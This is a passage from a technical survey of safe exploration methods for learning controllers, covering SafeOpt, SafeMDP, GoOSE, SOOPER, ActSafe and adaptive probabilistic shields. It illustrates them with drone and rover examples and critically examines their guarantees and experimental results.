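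SafeOpt then considers two kinds of certified setting. *Potential maximisers* are settings that may still be the best. *Potential expanders* are settings that would enlarge the region if their true score were as high as their upper bound. SafeOpt picks whichever setting in the two groups has the widest gap between its bounds. The original algorithm uses one function for both reward and safety, but later versions separate them.

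Suppose the drone has flown once at 1.3 and the bounds there are 0.1 and 0.9. The lower bound certifies settings up to 1.35, which adds no new settings on a grid with steps of 0.1. The upper bound would certify settings up to 1.75, so 1.3 is a potential expander. The setting 1.0 is also a potential expander, but its bounds are closer together, so the drone flies at 1.3 again. If further flights raise the lower bound there to 0.6, the region grows to 1.6. An ordinary optimistic algorithm could have tried 1.6 or 3.0 straight away.

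Growth stops when the lower bound at the edge is below 0.2, because the score could then fall below zero within one step of 0.1. The certified region can therefore end a little before the true limit. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants drop the Lipschitz rule and rely on the Gaussian process alone. With or without the rule, a wrong assumption about smoothness can let unsafe settings into the region.

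### A way in and a way back

SafeOpt can pick any certified setting next, whatever it picked before. A rover can't jump between places in this way, because it has to drive through everything in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends the method to such problems with an algorithm called SafeMDP. The algorithm assumes that the result of each move is known and certain, but it has to learn which states are safe.

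Let *S* be the current certified region. Three operators determine which states can join it:

- Safe(*S*) contains *S* and every state *s* for which some *s*′ in *S* satisfies *r*(*s*′) − ε − *L* × *d*(*s*, *s*′) > *h*. Here *r* is the true safety score and ε is the measurement error that the learner tolerates.
- Reach(*S*) contains *S* and every state that is one move away from *S*.
- Return(*X*, *S*) contains *S* and every state from which the rover can get back to *S* without leaving the set *X*.

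A state can join only if it is in Safe(*S*), Reach(*S*) and Return(Safe(*S*), *S*). The algorithm doesn't know *r*, so it uses the lower bound from the Gaussian process in place of *r* − ε.

Suppose the rover starts at cell A, surrounded by four others.

| Cell | Certified as safe? | Ways in | Ways out | Can join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, flat ground | Yes | From A | To A | Yes |
| C, a hollow | Yes | From A | Only to D | No |
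| D, sand | Not yet | From A and C | To A and E | No |
| E, a ledge | Yes | Only from D | To A | No |

The rover could stand in C without harm, but the only way out leads through D, which may be unsafe. It could roll down from E to A, but it can reach E only through D. The region therefore grows to A and B. If measurements at B then show that D is safe, the region can expand to include D, and also C, because the rover can now get back from there. The region expands to include E in the next round.

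SafeMDP needs a set of safe starting states among which the rover can move freely. It needs no separate fallback controller because the route back to the certified region serves as the fallback.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on real Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25 degrees. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations of SafeMDP, the rover explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater.

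Removing any part of the method made the result much worse. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return test but no safety test, it crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it measured the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could expand the region, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

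This experiment did not use the theorem's own safety margins. The bounds are √β standard deviations either side of the mean, and the theorem sets

β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ)

*B* limits how rough the safety function can be, γ measures how much *t* measurements can reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the formula gives a β of more than 8,000 at the first measurement, which puts the confidence bounds about 90 standard deviations from the mean. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which aims for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. The test shows that the three conditions work together, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the version they ran.

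### One set for moving and one for planning

SafeOpt and SafeMDP spend measurements on the whole boundary, even where there is little to gain beyond it. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls SafeOpt's expansion "undirected". Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a remedy called GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration. It keeps two sets of states, which differ in the bound they use:

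- pessimistic set: ℓ(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*
- optimistic set: *u*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) − ε ≥ *h*

Here *u* is the upper bound. The learner may visit only states in the pessimistic set. The optimistic set contains the states that more measurements might still show to be safe, so states outside it are not worth pursuing. In sequential problems, both sets also require that the learner be able to reach a state and return from it.

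In GoOSE, an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm that ignores safety proposes a target from the optimistic set, and GoOSE checks whether the target is also in the pessimistic set. If it is, the learner goes there; otherwise, the learner takes measurements at certified points that could show whether the target is safe.

In the drone example, suppose settings from 0.7 to 1.3 are certified, the bounds at 1.3 are 0.1 and 0.9, and ε = 0.1. If the reward-seeking algorithm proposes 1.1, the drone flies at 1.1 and makes no flights to test the boundary. If it proposes 1.6, more flights at 1.3 are worthwhile because the upper bound there could certify settings up to 1.7. Once the lower bound at 1.3 reaches 0.6, the drone may fly at 1.6. If the upper bound falls to 0.2 instead, and no other setting could certify more, GoOSE rules out 1.6 and the reward-seeking algorithm must propose a new target.

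How much exploration GoOSE avoids depends on where the targets are. If the reward-seeking algorithm keeps proposing points outside the certified region, GoOSE may have to explore as much as the earlier methods did, and its worst-case guarantee is no better than theirs. Some other designs have no separate target and instead add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain places.

GoOSE also needs fewer iterations to update its sets, because it repeats the tests within each iteration until nothing changes. In a row of 50 cells where each cell's lower bound certifies the next, SafeMDP needs 49 iterations to certify the whole row, while GoOSE needs one. On the small map above, a measurement that certified D would let C, D and E join the certified region in the same iteration.

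### Islands the learner never reaches

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one whose reward is within ε of the best *reachable* setting. A setting is reachable if a learner with estimates accurate to within ε for every score in its region could certify it step by step from the starting point. The best setting overall may not be reachable, and the theorems for methods of this kind do not guarantee finding it. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples it.

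The theorem for SafeMDP is similar. With the same probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified everything reachable to within ε. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also aims to find the best reachable option, but it certifies new points using only the Gaussian process.

Suppose the drone's controller is safe at settings up to 2.0, unsafe from there to 2.4, and safe again from 2.4 to 3.0, where the highest reward lies, and that the true score at 2.2 is −0.1. The score changes by at most 2 per unit, so at 1.9 it is at most −0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.5. Even a perfect measurement there would certify settings only up to 2.15. By the same calculation, a measurement at any other setting below 2.2 would certify no setting beyond 2.15. The learner therefore can't certify the safe settings from 2.4 to 3.0, however many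 flights it makes.

With two or more settings to adjust, the learner may be able to go round an unsafe patch, unless the patch surrounds the island. If engineers know a safe setting on the island, they can supply it as a second starting point. This works for SafeOpt, which can jump between settings, but not in the same way for SafeMDP, whose theorem requires a safe path between any two starting states. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, whose method appears below, mention extensions of SafeOpt for separate safe regions.

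### When moves can go wrong

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that the rover always reaches its intended cell. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption but still requires known probabilities for where each action leads. Suppose a rover is driving along a ridge one cell wide and might skid off either side. The next cell on the ridge is safe, so a check of only the intended destination would approve the move. The paper's *arrival* operator rejects it because every cell where the rover might end up must be in the region.

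Their *return* operator requires each state to have an action that has some chance of bringing the rover closer to home and no chance of taking it out of the region. It then removes any state from which the rover could skid into a state with no such action, and repeats this until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the rover gets home with probability 1, although it may need many attempts.

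Shinde and colleagues compared their method with a version of GoOSE modified to check the intended next state before each move. They ran 80 trials of each method on a grid where the robot moved as intended only 35 percent of the time. They ran another 425 trials of each in a continuous version, where the robot could end up anywhere near its intended position. In a third test, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far.

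| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | GoOSE-based | 35% | 65% |
| Grid | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous | GoOSE-based | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% |
| Containers | GoOSE-based | 36.36% | 50.9% |
| Containers | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 76.36% | 0% |

Ignoring skids clearly made the older approach unsafe in these tests. With only 80 trials on the grid, the new method's true failure rate could still be up to about 4 percent. The continuous version omits the return test to keep the computation manageable, so the robot can get stuck. In about 23 percent of that version's trials, the robot neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. A variant that relaxed its safety bounds whenever it ran out of targets reached the goal in 88 percent of trials and broke the limit in about 10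 percent.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method that doesn't assume the probabilities are known. It certifies whole control plans instead of individual states, starting from at least one plan known to be safe. It certifies a new plan only if the system is likely enough to be in the safe region at each moment and likely enough to end somewhere engineers can reset it. The reset condition replaces the return test. The safety condition limits the risk at each moment, not over the whole run.

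Learning the probabilities takes far more data. For a sufficiently smooth system, their bound allows for *N* plans, where *N* is on the order of 1/η³ and η is the permitted uncertainty, and up to about *N*³ runs of each plan. Halving η would then mean 8 times as many plans and 512 times as many runs of each.

In Brogat-Motte and colleagues' simulation of a vehicle in a square area, 1,000 iterations took under 32 minutes. They then tested how well the model predicted the safety of 1,000 plans. The mean squared error was 0.002 with no safety limit during learning, but 0.70 with the permitted risk at 10 percent, which is very high for a quantity between 0 and 1. The error was higher under the limit because the model had little information about plans the learner had never been allowed to try. They also note that exploration may stop within the connected set of plans around the first safe one,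 so the learner may never reach separate islands of safe plans.

### The cost of computing the region

The computing time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. In a simulated robot-arm task with 410 trials, SafeOpt took about an hour to choose its last setting, while their method, CoLSafe, took 12.3 seconds.

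CoLSafe's region grew faster than SafeOpt's at first but stopped growing by about the 60th trial, and SafeOpt eventually certified a larger region. One reason is that a measurement a distance λ away can differ from the local value by as much as *L* × λ, and averaging more measurements doesn't remove this error. With the values used in the experiments, *L* = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, the average has to be at least 0.875 above the safety limit before CoLSafe can certify anything. A smaller λ reduces this margin but leaves fewer measurements to average.

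*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapted the idea to sequential problems, using pessimistic and optimistic sets and testing whether the agent can reach a state and return from it. The algorithm keeps running totals for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals nearby, so the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data. On a map of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds and broke no safety limits, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and broke the limit once.

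Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The first figure can't be right for the map they describe, which has 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. The difference in computing time doesn't depend on that count. But they acknowledge that their method needs more iterations, and a real rover could spend much longer driving to the extra measurement sites than the ten seconds of computing the method saves.

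## Optimistic planning with a pessimistic fallback

SafeOpt and its successors keep an explicit record of which settings or states are safe. This works for a few controller settings or a map of grid cells, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl and colleagues, presents SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which decides whether to allow each action when the learner proposes it, without keeping such a record. To decide, it uses a learned model of the system and a fallback policy from a simulator or old data.

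### One episode

Every episode has a cost budget *d*. At step *t*, the monitor allows the learner's action *a* in state *s* if

*C*ₜ + γᵗ *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*

*C*ₜ is the cost so far, γ is the discount factor, and *Q* is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the system takes this action and the fallback controls it from then on. If the sum of *C*ₜ and the discounted *Q* reaches the budget, the fallback takes over.

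*Q* is the model's predicted cost plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the predicted path. Suppose a drone has a budget of 10 units of wear per delivery, and the learner plans to fly it through a gap between two buildings. The table ignores discounting.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Uncertainty penalty | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the gap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Learner |
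| Fly further in | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 11.6 | Fallback |
| Fly further in, 20 deliveries later | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 9.2 | Learner |

On the first delivery, the fallback turns the drone around inside the gap and finishes by another route. If that takes 2 more units, the delivery uses 6 in total and leaves 4 unused. But the drone has measured how the air moves near the entrance. After 20 deliveries, the penalty has fallen to 1.2, and the monitor allows the action it rejected before.

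### Turning uncertainty into a cost

An exact worst-case estimate would require a search through the whole confidence set for the model in which the fallback does worst, which is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the fallback in a single fitted model and raises the cost of each step:

cost used by the monitor = *c*(*s*, *a*) + λ *u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *c* is the ordinary cost and *u* is the model's uncertainty about the next state. In the experiments, *u* comes from the disagreement between several neural networks trained on the same data. In the drone example, λ is 6, and the total uncertainty along the path into the gap is 0.6 at first and 0.2 later.

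Wendl and colleagues prove that the raised cost is at least the worst-case cost if

λ = *C̄* × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √*n*) β/σ

*C̄* is an upper bound on the cost of one step, *n* is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence set, and σ is the size of the random noise. The penalty includes the factor 1/(1 − γ) because one wrong prediction can affect the cost of every later step. The penalty grows as the noise shrinks, because even a small prediction error then means the system reaches a state that was almost impossible under the model.

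This λ can be very large. With *C̄* = 1, γ = 0.99, *n* = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, it is about 5,900, so a total uncertainty of 0.002 would use up the drone's whole budget. In practice, λ is a setting to tune. Wendl and colleagues varied it in a simulated task where a cart swings up a pole. Higher values kept costs within the limit more reliably but earned slightly less reward.

### Ending imagined trajectories at the override

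Between episodes, the learner trains on trajectories that its model generates. If these trajectories left out the monitor's interventions, the simulated drone could fly straight through the gap and collect a reward of 90 at the far end. The learner would then propose this route on every delivery, and the monitor would stop the drone each time.

SOOPER therefore applies the monitor's test to the imagined trajectories as well. If the monitor would override the learner at step *k*, the trajectory ends there, and its value is

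reward before step *k* + γᵏ × (fallback's lowest expected reward from there)

The lowest expected reward is the minimum over all models in the confidence set. If the drone would earn 20 before the override in the gap and the fallback would then earn at least 30, the route is worth 50, not 90. The learner would choose a route over the roofs that earns 70 without an override, but if the best such route earned only 45, it would enter the gap and let the fallback finish the delivery.

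SAILR penalises every override equally. In SOOPER, the loss from an override depends on how much worse the fallback would do than the learner, so engineers don't have to choose a penalty.

In simulated cart-pole and race-car tasks, the number of overrides fell during training. A version without the early endings continued to incur high costs. Wendl and colleagues also tested a version that kept the monitor but trained the learner with an algorithm that handles the cost limit directly. This version learned more slowly than SOOPER and ended with lower rewards. With the early endings, the planning problem has no separate safety constraint, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

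### One bonus for exploration and expansion

The monitor limits the learner to behaviour that already looks safe, and the best policy may lie outside that limit. Suppose the drone could certify the route through the gap by hovering at the entrance and measuring the wind. Hovering earns no reward, so maximising reward alone gives the learner no reason to do it. Wendl and colleagues therefore distinguish *exploration*, which finds the most rewarding behaviour among what the monitor allows, from *expansion*, which gathers data so that the monitor can allow more behaviour.

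SOOPER uses one bonus for both. In the version that the proof analyses, the learner maximises the expected total of

γᵗ [ *r* + (λ_explore + λ_expand) *u* ]

where *r* is the reward in the planning problem, including the credit for the fallback. The uncertainty *u* is the same quantity that the monitor penalises. The learner therefore looks for informative flights, while the monitor stops those whose uncertainty is too expensive for the budget. The exploration part has support from *SOMBRL* (2025), which shows that adding model uncertainty to the reward has the effect of optimistic exploration. This avoids a search for the most rewarding model in the confidence set.

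The proof gives formulas for both weights, but the one for λ_expand depends on how close the optimal policy comes to the budget, which nobody knows before learning. Engineers therefore have to tune the weights. In the cart-pole task, a small bonus kept the learner in too small a safe region, and a large one made it explore for too long.

### Methods that expand first

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier algorithm from the same research group, explores before it pursues the reward. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores the task and, in each episode, runs whichever certified policy leads to the most uncertain trajectories. ActSafe has no fallback that takes over during an episode, because it certifies each policy as a whole before running it.

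In theory, ActSafe certifies policies much as SafeOpt certifies settings. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

*P*(π′) + *D*(π, π′) ≤ *d*

*P* is the worst-case expected cost of π′, and *D* limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. This limit can be very loose. For example, if an episode has 100 steps with a maximum cost of 1 per step, the noise is 0.1, and the dynamics and costs change by at most 1 per unit of action, *D* is already about 100 when the two policies' actions differ by only 0.001 throughout. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to evaluate in continuous systems. Their practical version directly estimates each policy's worst-case cost across the models.

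With high probability, ActSafe provably stays safe in every episode and, after the expansion phase, can find a policy close to the best reachable one. The number of expansion episodes shown to be enough grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

The theorem does not cover the reward earned during expansion, and Wendl and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily low. If the fallback earns 40 units per delivery and the drone spends 50 deliveries collecting data for no reward, it earns 2,000 less than the fallback would have. *DOPE* (2021), a forerunner for finite problems, instead runs a known safe policy for the first episodes, then plans optimistically about reward and pessimistically about the constraint. SOOPER can earn reward while it expands. Expanding first still makes sense if rewards during training don't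 matter, or if nobody has chosen the task yet.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tests, ActSafe collected data for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, then used its model to plan a swing-up. A version without pessimism incurred safety costs but reached a higher final reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first allowed 200,000 steps of data collection with no safety requirement, because a randomly initialised network contains no information about danger. After that, ActSafe exceeded the safety limits much less than the other methods.

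### The guarantees and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within the budget. Their regret theorem is that, with the same probability, the total regret over *N* episodes is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) √*N*

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The two theorems rest on these assumptions:

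- Each next state includes independent, normally distributed noise of a fixed size.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty change gradually, at no more than known rates, and rewards and costs have upper limits.
- The model can represent the true dynamics, whose complexity is below a known limit.
- The confidence sets contain the true dynamics in every episode, except with probability δ.
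- The fallback stays within the budget under every model in the initial confidence set.
- From every state, the fallback's true expected cost is no higher than the optimal policy's. Only the regret theorem needs this.
- The optimal policy stays strictly below the budget, and the fallback's actions include some normally distributed randomness. These also matter only for regret.

The proofs assume that the reward and cost functions are known, but Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned ones. If the fallback has a higher cost than the optimal policy in some states, SOOPER may never reach the optimum. In that case, it converges to the best policy from which this fallback could always take over without exceeding the cost budget.

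The safety proof has a gap even if every assumption holds. It shows that, before each action the learner takes, the average cost of handing over to the fallback afterwards is below the budget. It then treats the time of the override as fixed, although overrides tend to follow unlucky outcomes.

Suppose the learner proposes an action after which the fallback's remaining cost will be 0 in calm air or 18 in a gust, with equal probability. The average is 9, so a monitor with a budget of 10 allows the action. If there is a gust, the fallback takes over and the delivery costs 18. If the air is calm, the learner still has the whole budget and can take another action with an average cost of 9. Both actions pass the test, but the average cost of the delivery is (18 + 9)/2 = 13.5, which exceeds the budget.

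Threshold shields have the same weakness, and the same remedy should work if the learner has to divide its budget among the possible next states in advance. The excess is small if chance has little effect on the fallback's cost from one step to the next. The uncertainty penalty also leaves some slack, but this shrinks as the model improves. The regret proof relies on the safety theorem at one step, so it has the same gap. ActSafe avoids the problem because it tests the expected cost of a whole policy.

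The proof rules out one version of the problem because the fallback keeps control until the episode ends. If the learner could resume control after the fallback had a lucky stretch, it could use up the margin gained there, which is needed to offset the unlucky runs.

The regret bound is also uninformative for short runs. The bound on average regret per episode tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of *N*. Even if Γ grows as slowly as ln *N*, this bound is proportional to (ln *N*)^3.5/√*N*, which rises until about episode 1,100 and then falls. The constant in front can also be huge. For one action between −1 and 1, it includes a factor of about 3,000 if the fallback's randomness has a standard deviation of 0.5, and more than 10⁸⁶ if the standard deviation is 0.1. For realistic amounts of training, the experiments are much better evidence.

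### Tests in simulation and on a race car

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback under one set of dynamics and then let SOOPER learn under another. For the cart-pole, they changed the pole's length and the motor's strength. For the race car, the training simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground. The other tasks were a robot driving to a goal among obstacles, a walking humanoid and a simpler two-legged walker.

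SOOPER was the only method to stay within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks. Its final rewards matched or beat those of SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems wherever those methods were also safe. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could still have exceeded the limit. The theorem also defines safety by average cost, but it uses discounted costs and the experiments didn't.

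SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it controlled the cart-pole from three small greyscale images instead of exact positions and speeds, and its reward was close to the best possible. In a test on all five simulated tasks, random disturbances of up to 0.25 in actions that range from −1 to 1 caused no violations, although the theory doesn't cover this kind of noise.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in both the motors and the position measurements. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision counted far more than a light touch. With a fallback that came from a simulator, SOOPER stayed within the limit over five repetitions of about 100 iterations each and ended with roughly twice the fallback's reward. It also improved safely on a fallback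 trained from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

Besides keeping the learner safe, the fallback can speed up learning, because the learner can start from a copy of it. Wendl and colleagues tested this in a navigation task by halving the size of the goal, which makes it harder to find by chance. SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. When the learner started from scratch, it failed to master the task within 200 episodes. When it started from the pretrained policy but used a fallback that only braked, it learned safely but more slowly.

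These experiments use neural networks whose uncertainty estimates have not been proven accurate. They show that the combination can work on a fast physical machine, but not how often it would fail over thousands of hours.

### Sampling models instead of penalising uncertainty

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods are often too cautious and need careful tuning of the bonus. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, their follow-up to SOOPER, shares several authors with it and replaces both the penalty and the bonus.

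For safety, they draw a number of possible models and require each policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If at least one sample is close enough to the real system, the policy is safe there too. The number of samples that guarantees this with probability 1 − δ is

ln δ / ln(1 − *p*), where *p* = exp(−*n*(*B*²/2 + φ))

*B* limits how far the dynamics may differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With *n* = 4, δ = 0.05 and *B* = φ = 1, about 1,200 samples are enough. Raising *B* to 2 and φ to 3 increases that number to about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples suffice in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those smaller numbers.

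To encourage exploration, they require a minimum expected uncertainty along each planned trajectory. If the most rewarding policy meets this minimum, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration stops. On the pendulum task, this method approached the best reward faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. On the race car, it improved on its starting policy and stayed safe in three repetitions, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

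### Resets, average costs and the first policy

SOOPER depends on resets between episodes. In the proof, the fallback keeps control until the episode ends, so in a single endless run the learner would never act again after the fallback first took over. A person can put the race car back at the start, but a drone that has landed on a distant roof is harder to reset. Both Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. list learning without resets as an open problem.

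The monitor also works with average costs, so it can allow an action with a small chance of a crash. A higher crash cost makes the monitor stricter, but engineers then have to decide how many units of ordinary wear are equivalent to a crash. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular dangerous states to future work.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that the fallback stay within the budget under every model in the initial set. If the drone's fallback has an expected cost of 6 in winds of up to 5 m/s and 12 in winds of up to 10 m/s, it meets a budget of 10 only if the engineers exclude the stronger winds. Engineers may have to narrow the initial set to find an acceptable fallback, which risks excluding the real system. SOOPER can shrink the set as data arrive, but the first episode depends entirely on the engineers' assumptions.

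## Shields that learn their own transition model

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need samples of every action in every state before the learner starts, which nobody can safely collect with a real drone. A shield could instead start out cautious and relax as the learner explores behind it and collects data. But this brings back the pessimist's problem, because the shield blocks any action whose risk is unknown, so the learner never collects the data that could show the action to be safe.

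*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, studies this problem in systems with a finite number of states. The engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The learner has to start every episode in the same state, as a real machine would, so it can't jump to a dangerous state to take a sample.

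### Explore, count, recompute

The method repeats a loop:

1. The learner runs 1,000 episodes behind the current shield, while the software counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. From these counts, the software estimates a range for every transition probability.
3. From these ranges, the software computes the risk of each action over the next 100 steps.
4. The new shield allows the actions whose risk is at most 5 percent.

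If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky action and any others whose risk is within 1 percentage point of the lowest. We call this the *least-bad rule*.

Suppose the range for an action's failure probability starts at almost 0 to 1, and this starting range counts as much as ten observations. As long as the data stay consistent with the current ranges, the default formula gives, after *N* tries and *F* failures:

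lower end = *F*/(*N* + 10), upper end = (*F* + 10)/(*N* + 10)

If a drone has taken a shortcut 40 times and clipped a wall on 5 of those flights, the estimated probability of clipping the wall ranges from 10 to 30 percent. Brorholt and colleagues use this range as an example, with a limit of 20 percent. A *robust* shield blocks the shortcut because the upper end of the range is above the limit, while an *optimistic* shield allows it because the lower end is below the limit.

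Another 67 flights with 8 more failures would bring the upper end of the range just below 20 percent, and the robust shield would then allow the shortcut. But the shield blocks those flights, so the range stays at 10 to 30 percent however many episodes the learner runs, and the shortcut stays blocked just as it would if the data had shown it to be dangerous.

The optimistic shield collects the missing data, but the learner fails some of the time while it does so. If an action's true failure rate is 30 percent, the lower end of the estimated range passes 20 percent only after about 20 tries and six failures. There may be many more failures, because the shield changes only once every 1,000 episodes.

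These ranges have no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tested ranges with one, based on Hoeffding's inequality. For a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions and 90 percent confidence overall, the margin after 40 flights would be about plus or minus 35 percentage points. Such wide ranges make the blocking problem worse, and in some tests they never became narrow enough for the shield to work as intended.

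### Stuck on a familiar route

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations on five simulated tasks with 202 to 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. They compared their shields with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities and with an unshielded learner that was only penalized for failing. In most tasks, the adaptive shield allowed about as many failures during training as the oracle did.

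In the gravity task, the learner earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well and fails if it falls in. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 99.2 percent of episodes because the rewards outweighed the penalty for failing. With the default adaptive shield, it failed in about 4 percent and earned a reward of 8.27. The oracle's policy failed in 4.5 percent and earned 19.86. Having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

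The result was less expected in the aircraft task, where an aircraft has to keep its vertical distance from another one that changes altitude at random. The final policies failed in 8.3 percent of episodes with the default robust shield and in 5.2 percent with one of the less cautious alternatives.

Brorholt and colleagues explain that the learner first finds an imperfect route and flies it often. The ranges along that route narrow, so it looks safer than routes the learner has hardly tried, and the shield then forces the learner to stay on it. Suppose the drone has only two routes, the shortcut above and a detour it has never flown. The worst-case risk is 30 percent for the shortcut and almost 100 percent for the detour. Both exceed a 20 percent limit, so the least-bad rule applies and permits only the shortcut. The drone keeps clipping walls even if the detour is perfectly safe. In the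 aircraft task, the shield used this rule most of the time, because it takes a lot of data to learn how the other aircraft moves.

The same rule can make the first robust shield permissive. With no data, the worst-case probability of failure may be close to 1 for every action. All actions are then within a percentage point of the safest, so the shield blocks very little. This fits the results in three of the tasks, where the reward dropped when the first shield based on data replaced it after 1,000 episodes, then recovered as the learner adapted.

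Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help, and no single interval was best for all five tasks. In the aircraft task, the final policies failed in 12.9 percent of episodes with updates every 250 episodes, and in 7.0 percent with updates every 2,000. One possible reason is that an early update ties the learner to whichever route it tried first. But in the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes gave no failures and a reward of −2.32, while updating every 2,000 gave 8.2 percent failures and a reward of 12.92.

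### How far ahead to look

The shield's look-ahead had a much larger effect in the gravity task:

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

The limit was 5 percent in every row, but it is stricter in rows with a longer look-ahead. A policy with a 0.1 percent risk per step has a total risk of 0.6 percent over 6 steps and 9.5 percent over 100, so it meets the limit only over the shorter look-ahead. A robust shield also assumes the worst case at every step, so a longer look-ahead accumulates more estimation uncertainty as well as more real risk.

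In another task, the learner chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the more rewarding road and failed in 40.1 percent of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. A warning halfway down the road would be useless because the learner can no longer turn back. The look-ahead made little difference in the other three tasks. Aircraft episodes, for instance, last only 20 steps, so a longer look-ahead changes nothing.

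### Random actions that bypass the shield

To get around the blocking problem, Brorholt and colleagues gave the learner a 5 percent chance at each step of taking a random action, including actions the shield would block. When they restricted these random actions to the ones the shield allowed, the learner eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. As a result, it missed more promising routes in two of the five tasks.

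The bypass removes any guarantee during training. The learner takes about five random actions per 100 steps, and the shield has no influence on them. Suppose a drone is flying beside a wall and one of its four actions would cause a crash. The chance of taking that action at random is 0.05/4, or 1.25 percent, per step, which comes to about 22 percent over 20 steps. Even a shield that knew the exact probabilities couldn't prevent this. Engineers can switch off the random actions after training, but Heck and colleagues showed that threshold shields still don't bound the risk of a whole run.

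The bypass is also an inefficient way to explore. To follow an unfamiliar route through three states where the shield blocks it, the drone would need to draw three particular random actions in a row, which has a 1 in 80³ (1 in 512,000) chance. This may be why the learner kept to narrow paths in one task, while the oracle shield let it explore more widely around its route. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring under-explored actions, or starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. Both would speed up learning, but neither would restore a guarantee during training.

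A shield can become less restrictive and still keep its guarantee if experts supply more of the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming framework in which an expert writes a safety model with some unknown quantities, along with statistically sound rules for estimating them during operation. For a car, the unknown might be how slippery the road is. Braking tests far from a wall would then show how well the car can brake near one, so the car wouldn't need to take risks to get the data.

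### Learning the states as well

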